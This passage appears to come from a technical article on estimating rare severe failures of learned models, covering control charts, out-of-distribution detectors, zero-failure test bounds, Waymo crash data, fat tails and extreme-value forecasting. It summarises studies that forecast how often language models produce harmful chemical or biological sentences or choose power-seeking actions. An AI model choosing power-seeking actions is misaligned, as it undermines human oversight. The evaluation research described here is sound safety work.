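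In simulations with a target of one false alarm per 200 points, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 points before an alarm when forecasts were calibrated, and 14 to 43 when they were miscalibrated. Franck and colleagues then trained an image classifier to distinguish vehicles from animals, leaving aeroplanes and birds out of the training data. The chart raised no alarm during 3,500 familiar images. When aeroplanes and birds began to make up half of the images, it raised an alarm at the 33rd image. But they tried four versions of the chart, each set for a different kind of miscalibration, and two missed the change. They also expect slower detection if new kinds of object appear only occasionally.

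### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector works without correct answers to compare against, and it can flag an input before anyone uses the model's output. It scores each input, for example by its distance from the training examples in a network's internal representation. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the model's answer or passes the case to a person.

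Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Another is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones. Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are when the model is in use. A detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.99 if both sets of scores are normal with equal spread. But if one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2% of the inputs it flags are unfamiliar.

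Luis and colleagues flagged unusual chest X-rays by their distance from the average image in a network's internal representation. They flagged 78 of 898 images at one trust, and 90% of those had quality problems, such as poor positioning. However, they derived the threshold from the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so it would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection. They also didn't test whether the AI systems made more errors on the flagged images.

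Developers must build detectors without seeing all the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive later, which limits what any learning method can guarantee. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that successful detection is impossible to learn in some settings and gives conditions under which it is possible in others. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many regions of familiar inputs, and a detector that works for one region can fail for another.

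Further assumptions can make detection learnable. If a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector can accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs described by two or more numbers are:

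| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Can the developer know in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known minimum distance | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Sufficiently smooth density | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Convex familiar region (no dents or holes) | no | no |
| Convex familiar region, and familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

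Even when the number of examples needed is known, it may be impractically large. If each of 20 features is divided into ten intervals, placing one example in every cell of the resulting grid takes $10^{20}$ examples. These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have more convenient properties.

A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make a severe error on a familiar one. In the earlier example of a log with 20 severe failures in 10,000 runs, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have prevented about 19 failures if such inputs were the main cause, but none if the cause was a heavy tail of errors on familiar inputs.

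### Control charts in hospitals

*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (2025) describes control charts for a deep-learning system that outlines organs for radiotherapy. This use fits the assumptions of factory quality control unusually well because the task is fixed, overlap and distance measures show how closely an outline matches a reference, and clinicians normally review outlines before treatment.

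After an upgrade of the planning software, the charts flagged fewer outliers for the heart and more for the humerus, the upper arm bone. The humerus had no shifts in trend under the old version but four under the new one, and its moving average left the control limits. The other 12 shifts in trend were temporary and stayed within the limits. Separate charts for each organ revealed a sustained change that an average over all organs could have hidden. The charts are less suited to detecting rare severe errors. One of the measures, the 95th percentile of the distances between two outlines, ignores the largest 5% of those distances.

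Luis and colleagues also charted how often two commercial systems reported each finding on past chest X-rays, adjusting for patients' age and sex. The charts signalled four changes, including one system's more frequent reports of a mediastinal mass (a growth in the middle of the chest). But each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 such charts would give four false alarms on average, and the study did not correct for the number of charts. The charts also did not measure whether the systems' reports were correct. The researchers lost the second trust's data for this analysis because the platform deleted them after 30 days.

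In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few practical reports on monitoring when they expanded their monitoring of the 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic had released into its radiology practice. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of hospitals in a national American sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those did not check continuously for drift.

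### The first severe failure

Monitoring works best for sustained changes and frequent faults because evidence about them accumulates quickly. If a failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, the next 100 outputs will contain about ten failures instead of one. If the rate of severe failures rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, it takes 100,000 outputs and about ten severe failures to get the same evidence. A chart could raise an alarm at the first severe failure, but only after it had happened.

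Even an unchanging model that fails severely once in a million outputs may do so on its first day of use, while every control chart is within its limits. Staff can then withdraw the model or block similar inputs, which may prevent a second failure. Preventing the first requires stopping the output before anyone acts on it. A detector can do this only if the input looks unfamiliar, and a human reviewer can catch the error only if it is noticeable. A developer who wants to know the probability of that first failure must estimate it before release.

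## What a test without failures can prove

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate before release is to run the model many times and count the failures. If severe failures are rare, the count is often zero, but a test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Because each run either passes or fails, this limit holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, as long as the runs are independent and resemble real use.

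### The 3/n bound

Suppose each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which is small unless $p$ is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$ for small $p$, and $\ln 20=2.996$. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

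| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Duration at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that 95% confidence here means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a test without failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test.

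A model's failure rate must be well below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

### When a few tests fail

If $k$ of $n$ tests fail, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom ni p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025 .$$

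The lower limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. If $k=0$, the lower limit is zero. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The more familiar normal approximation takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. The table compares the two intervals for large $n$ and small failure rates. Dividing each figure by $n$ gives the failure rate.

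| Failures | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 3.80 to 16.20 | 16.96 |

The one-sided limit is lower than the top of the exact interval because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side instead of 2.5% on each. With no failures, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the model never fails, however small the test.

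### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the classical argument that some systems need failure rates too low for testing to demonstrate. Their main example is the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable because it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

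In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain longest are those that rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which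 about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need only 1.3 years on average to see a failure at the target rate. This doesn't help with flight-control software, which processes ten or more inputs a second. A model that reads hospital scans is closer to the one-input-a-day case, but someone must know the correct diagnosis for every test scan. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and agree that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and the method for judging outputs is correct.

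The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also gives a simple Bayesian version of the argument. Someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without failure should give probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

to another $t$ hours without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only 0.1%.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical systems, though the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely low failure rates. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on the failure rate that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The lowest demonstrable rate depends on the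 system and the other evidence available.

### Adding prior evidence

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so the $3/n$ bound requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

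Zhao and colleagues argue that this calculation leaves out what engineers know before road testing. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would include that knowledge, but it needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence, after testing, that the rate is at most $p$, the level the assessor wants to demonstrate.

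If there are no failures, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ clean miles, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 2.11. Since $n$ clean miles multiply the odds by about $e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$,

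$$n=\frac{\ln 2.11}{1.09\times10^{-8}-1.09\times10^{-10}}\approx 69\text{ million miles},$$

a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the same calculation gives 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

Most of the final confidence in the first case comes from the prior, so the method depends on having good reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could rest on a simple safety system, separate from the learned driving model, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who began with no opinion, and then saw a development method succeed on all of its first ten products, would put the expected chance of success on the next at 11/12, or 92%. And few developers know that their earlier products met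 such a demanding target.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million clean miles on its first software version, and the company then replaces that software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles. An assessor who is 80% confident needs 170 million, more than were needed for the first version, because the strong prior belief applied only to the first version.

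### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The table gives the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, with exact 95% intervals that treat the human rates as known.

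| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt must be about the comparison itself. For example, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because police never hear of about 32% of them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The count of serious crashes leaves out any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

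The same mileage shows very little about deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, though that rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo considers its mileage too small for separate statistics on deaths and doesn't publish a count. With no deaths, the 95% upper limit would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09, and with one death it would be 1.75. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, assuming the remaining crashes are not unusually deadly. Extrapolating from near-failures to failures likewise requires assumptions about the tail.

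Crash counts also include crashes that a learned model did not cause. Waymo's analysis includes crashes regardless of fault. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes up to mid-2025 and judged that arguably the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a detached wheel, not by the software.

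### Tests that do not match deployment

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven relatively few miles on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a California freeway. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways on 11 November. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

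The 82% reduction describes a different kind of failure on different roads, so the freeway incidents don't contradict it. They show why a failure rate from one setting shouldn't be applied to another. If no situation is more than $B$ times as common in use as in testing, the density-ratio bound raises the limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to $3B/n$, but it gives no limit for situations that never occurred in testing.

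Even when a test includes a situation, it may contain too few examples to show how often the model fails in it. If one input in 100,000 involves a construction closure, a test of a million random inputs will include about ten closures. The model could pass all ten by luck even if it fails in 25% of closures.

The system may also change between testing and use. California had already restricted Waymo's freeway driving after similar incidents in May. The company made corrections and gradually resumed in late July, but its cars still entered construction zones. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older versions drove some of the accumulated miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that analysing each version separately would leave too little data.

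### Failures that arrive together

Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so three cars entering one closure are not three independent failures. Shared software can also make a test without failures look much more informative than it is.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical cars, and on one day in 1,000 some unusual condition makes all of them fail. Each car's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per day. A 300-day trial has a 74% chance of producing no failures. If it does, the company will have 300,000 failure-free car-days, and the $3/n$ bound would give a limit of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the true rate. But only the days are independent, so $n$ should be 300, which gives a limit of 1%. When the failure comes, it affects all 1,000 cars at once, so emergency services may be unable to cope even if the average rate is acceptable. *Demonstrating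 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like this by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a further unknown.

A common safeguard is to run several different programs and take a majority vote. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If all three always fail on the same inputs, the chance is about 1 in 280.

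Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Two programs written independently both fail with probability

$$\operatorname{E}[h(x)^2]=\operatorname{E}[h(x)]^2+\operatorname{Var}[h(x)],$$

which is higher than the independent figure, $\operatorname{E}[h(x)]^2$, unless every input is equally hard. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Learned models fitted to the same examples have a further reason to fail together, since they lack the same information.

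### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A developer might hope to avoid these limits by calculating a failure rate from theory instead of measuring it. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

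Suppose the reported chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability. The total is then about 1,000 times the reported figure, and lowering that figure further would hardly change the total.

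The same formula applies to Six Sigma. A centred process produces 0.002 defects per million if it follows the normal distribution and 1,060 per million if it follows the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. A 1% chance that it follows the t distribution instead of the normal raises its expected defect rate to about 10.6 per million.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular case, and a mistake in the calculation. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 1 to 10 papers in 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, so serious errors are probably more common. A careful safety analysis may be more reliable than scientific papers in general, but hardly by the factor of a million that a one-in-a-billion claim would need. *Judicial Review of Uncertain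 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was below $10^{-40}$.

One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate probabilities, but when the calculated probability is close to zero, the true one can be much higher but only slightly lower. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the problem never goes away. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. However, two tests that judge outputs by the same faulty method are not independent, no matter how many clean runs each contains.

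## Forecasting failures worse than any yet seen

By August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since January. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that, under a normal distribution, a loss that large should occur on one trading day in about $1.3\times10^{135}$ years, far less often than the once in 100,000 years that commentators had guessed. Even a five-standard-deviation loss should occur only once in about 14,000 years. *WARNING* (2010) describes a less extreme case from the same episode, in which a stock-trading strategy lost about 25% in three days. That was a seven-standard-deviation loss, which a normal model predicts once in 6.4 billion years.

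*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies Bayes' theorem to a similar excuse from 1998, when partners in a failed hedge fund blamed a ten-standard-deviation event. The probability of a loss that large is about $10^{-23}$ under a normal distribution, but about 7 in 100,000 under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance. Even someone who had given the t distribution only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right would be practically certain of it after one such loss, so the loss is strong evidence against the normal model and hardly any evidence of bad luck.

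Heavy tails alone don't explain August 2007 either. Under the same t distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss occurs about once in 2,100 years, and several in a row would be far rarer if the days were independent. The standard deviation had probably risen since the bank last estimated it. If it had risen tenfold, the losses were only 2.5 times the new standard deviation, and larger losses occur about once in 160 trading days even under a normal distribution. As with the log of model failures discussed earlier, either a heavy tail or a shift in the distribution can produce losses that are virtually impossible under the old model.

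### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks usually summarise the tail of their losses with two figures. The 99% value at risk is the level that losses exceed on 1% of days, and the expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. Both definitions also apply to the errors of a learned model. For a power law with tail index $\alpha$ above 1, the expected shortfall is about $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the value at risk. This ratio is 4/3 when $\alpha=4$ and 3 when $\alpha=1.5$.

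The simplest estimates come straight from past data. With $N$ losses, of which $k$ make up the worst 1%, the estimated value at risk is the next largest loss after those $k$, and the estimated expected shortfall is the average of the $k$. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, show that if the losses are independent and $\alpha>2$, the variances of these estimates, relative to the squares of the true values, are approximately

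$$\frac{1}{k\alpha^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{k\alpha^2(\alpha-2)} .$$

The table gives the resulting standard errors for 1,000 losses, so that $k=10$.

| Tail index | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 11% | 21% |
| 2.5 | 13% | 31% |
| 2.1 | 15% | 71% |

Expected shortfall becomes unstable much faster because its average includes the largest losses. The variance of this average becomes infinite as the tail index approaches 2, and the expected shortfall is infinite when the index is 1 or below.

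Banking regulators have moved from value at risk to expected shortfall because it reflects the size of the worst losses. They use it at the 97.5% level, where more data are available, but Danielsson and Zhou calculate that it is less precise than the 99% value at risk whenever the tail index is below 6. In a large sample of American stocks, they estimated an index below 6 for every stock, with an average of 3.31. With 300 days of data, the 99% interval around a stock's value at risk ran on average from 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. With 5,000 days, or about 20 years, it still ran from 0.84 to 1.20 times the estimate.

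Value at risk, like a control chart, can still warn of a change even if it doesn't give a reliable probability for an extreme loss. According to The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), Goldman's risk indicators, including value at risk, suggested in December 2006 that something was wrong, and the bank looked more closely at its mortgage business. Neither sample estimate extends beyond the data.

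### The three limiting shapes

Extreme value theory supplies a formula for extending the tail. It does for the largest value in a sample roughly what the central limit theorem does for the average. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent values. If some choice of constants $a_n>0$ and $b_n$ makes $(M_n-b_n)/a_n$ settle down to a limiting distribution as $n$ grows, then apart from its location and scale, that limit has the distribution function

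$$\exp\!\big(-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\big)\quad\text{where } 1+\xi x>0,$$

or $\exp(-e^{-x})$ if $\xi=0$. The number $\xi$ determines which of three shapes it has.

| Limit | $\xi$ | Tail of the original distribution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | positive | close to a power law, with tail index $1/\xi$ | Pareto, Student t |
| Gumbel | zero | falls faster than any power law | normal, exponential, log-normal |
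| Reversed Weibull | negative | ends at a maximum value | uniform |

The Gumbel group contains both the light-tailed normal and the heavy-tailed log-normal, so a distribution with a Gumbel limit can have either a light or a heavy tail. The theorem also requires that some rescaling give a limit, and none does if, for example, the survival function falls only as fast as $1/\log x$.

When the condition holds, the same $\xi$ describes the values above a high threshold $u$. The amount by which they exceed it approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

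$$P(X-u>y\mid X>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the scale, and the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$ if $\xi=0$. Multiplying by the share of observations above $u$ gives an estimate of the survival function at $u+y$, even if no observation is that large.

If the analyst sets the threshold too low, the approximation is poor and ordinary values bias the estimates, but setting it too high leaves few observations and makes the estimates noisy. One way to choose it is to plot the average excess against the threshold. For a generalised Pareto distribution with $\xi<1$ this plot is a straight line, so the analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which it is roughly straight. The plot is least reliable at the highest thresholds, where each average is calculated from only a few points.

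For power laws, the Hill estimator gives the tail index directly. If $X$ follows a power law above $u$, then $P(\ln(X/u)>s\mid X>u)=e^{-\alpha s}$, so the logarithm of $X/u$ is exponential with mean $1/\alpha$. The estimator uses the observation ranked $k+1$ as the threshold and averages the logarithms for the $k$ larger ones:

$$\frac1{\hat\alpha}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}},$$

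where $X_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest observation. Its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt k$. The formula returns a positive index even when the data don't follow a power law, so analysts compute it for many values of $k$ and look for a range where it stays level, as Kwa and colleagues did for reward models.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs gives these ten largest errors, with the eleventh equal to 10:

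40, 26, 20, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11.5 and 11.

For these ten errors, $\ln(x/10)$ averages 0.50, so the Hill estimate of the tail index is $1/0.50 = 2.0$. About 1% of all errors exceed 10, so the fitted survival function above 10 is $0.01\,(x/10)^{-2}$. This is a generalised Pareto tail with $\xi=\tfrac12$ and $\beta=5$. The tail could also be exponential ($\xi=0$). The ten errors exceed 10 by 7.95 on average, so the fitted exponential survival function is $0.01\,e^{-(x-10)/7.95}$.

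| Error exceeded once in | Power law | 95% interval for the power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs | 32 | 20 to 110 | 28 |
| 10,000 inputs | 100 | 38 to 1,200 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 inputs | 1,000 | 150 to 145,000 | 83 |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the tail index, which could be anywhere from about 0.96 to 3.4. Each tenfold drop in probability beyond the threshold multiplies the estimate by a factor that depends on the index, so an error in the index compounds. The upper end of the interval is about six times the lower end at a probability of one in 1,000, and about 1,000 times the lower end at one in a million.

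The intervals also assume that the tail is a power law. An exponential tail agrees well with the power law at the edge of the data, but its prediction for the one-in-a-million error is only a twelfth as large. The ten errors aren't enough to determine which tail is right, because even under the exponential fit, there is about a 20% chance that the largest of ten such errors would be 40 or more.

### Forecasting from failure probabilities

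A pass/fail result has no size from which to extrapolate, but the probability of failure does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures of language models. An input may produce no failure in a test and still have a per-input failure probability $p$ of one in 10,000. Their method uses the differences between such probabilities:

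1. Take $m$ evaluation inputs, perhaps 1,000, and measure $p$ for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the survival function at the $i$-th highest as $i/(m+1)$, and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, by least squares.
4. For a deployment of $n$ inputs, find the score at which the line gives $S=1/n$. This is $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$.
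5. Convert it back to a probability, $p=\exp(-e^{-\psi})$, which is the forecast for the most dangerous of the $n$ inputs.

A straight line means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in $n$. If the line gives $p=10^{-8}$ for the most dangerous input in 100 and $10^{-6}$ for the most dangerous in 1,000, then $-\log p$ shrinks by a quarter each time. The forecast is therefore $10^{-4.5}$ for 10,000 inputs, $10^{-3.4}$ for 100,000, and $10^{-2.5}$, or about 1 in 340, for a million.

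The straight line corresponds to $\xi=0$, the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues justify that choice partly by analogy with training, where a language model's loss tends to fall as a power of the computation used. Searching through more inputs resembles doing more optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't establish the shape of the tail, so the method has to be judged by its results.

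For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four Claude models from 2024, two of them base models, would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability without sampling, but it is lower than the total probability of a harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for larger sets, and compared their method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm.

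| Quantity forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a given failure probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(The second row uses the probability of one key word in the sentence, since whole sentences were too improbable.)

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The straight line underestimated the highest failure probability in 34% of cases, and the normal distribution did so in 72%. For the share of inputs above a threshold, the normal distribution's error rose from 3.3 with 100 evaluation inputs to 4.0 with 1,000, probably because more data improved its fit to ordinary scores without correcting its tail.

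However, the baseline fits a normal curve to every score, while the straight line is fitted to only the top ten, so the comparison changes both the assumed shape and the data used. A normal curve fitted to only the highest scores might have done better.

The straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

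The third row of the table matters because a deployment can be risky without containing any especially dangerous input. If each of 100,000 inputs has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average log error was 1.05 for the straight line and 4.10 for the normal distribution. In a smaller test, they measured failure probabilities by sampling whole answers, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half. No forecast covered more than about 1,000 times as many inputs as the evaluation set, so the results provide little evidence about extrapolating from a thousand inputs to billions.

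### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the tail is log-linear, meaning the line stays nearly straight up to deployment scale. The second is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. They then split the forecast error into noise and terms that depend on the shape of the model's tail.

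The noise comes from the random positions of the ten highest scores. Measured in units of the tail's slope, it has the same distribution for every model, and it doesn't average to zero. The rank $i/(m+1)$ is right on average as a probability, but on a logarithmic scale it makes the top scores look less rare than they typically are, so the fitted line predicts scores that rise too quickly. For a deployment 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from a deployment 4.6 times as large as that, even when the tail is perfectly straight. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias, but the random scatter remains.

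Curvature makes the forecast too high if the scores' tail is lighter than exponential, because the highest scores then grow more slowly than the line, and too low if the tail is heavier. If the evaluation set is missing a rare kind of input, that always lowers the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using eleven language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They computed the score from the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

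The forecast can also be too high on real prompts. In another analysis with 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, it was too high on average for four of five scores, including a similar offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that three of these scores have tails that flatten towards a maximum, as a uniform distribution's does. Because the forecast can be wrong in either direction, developers can't correct the method by always adding the same margin.

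### Why no forecaster can see a missing kind

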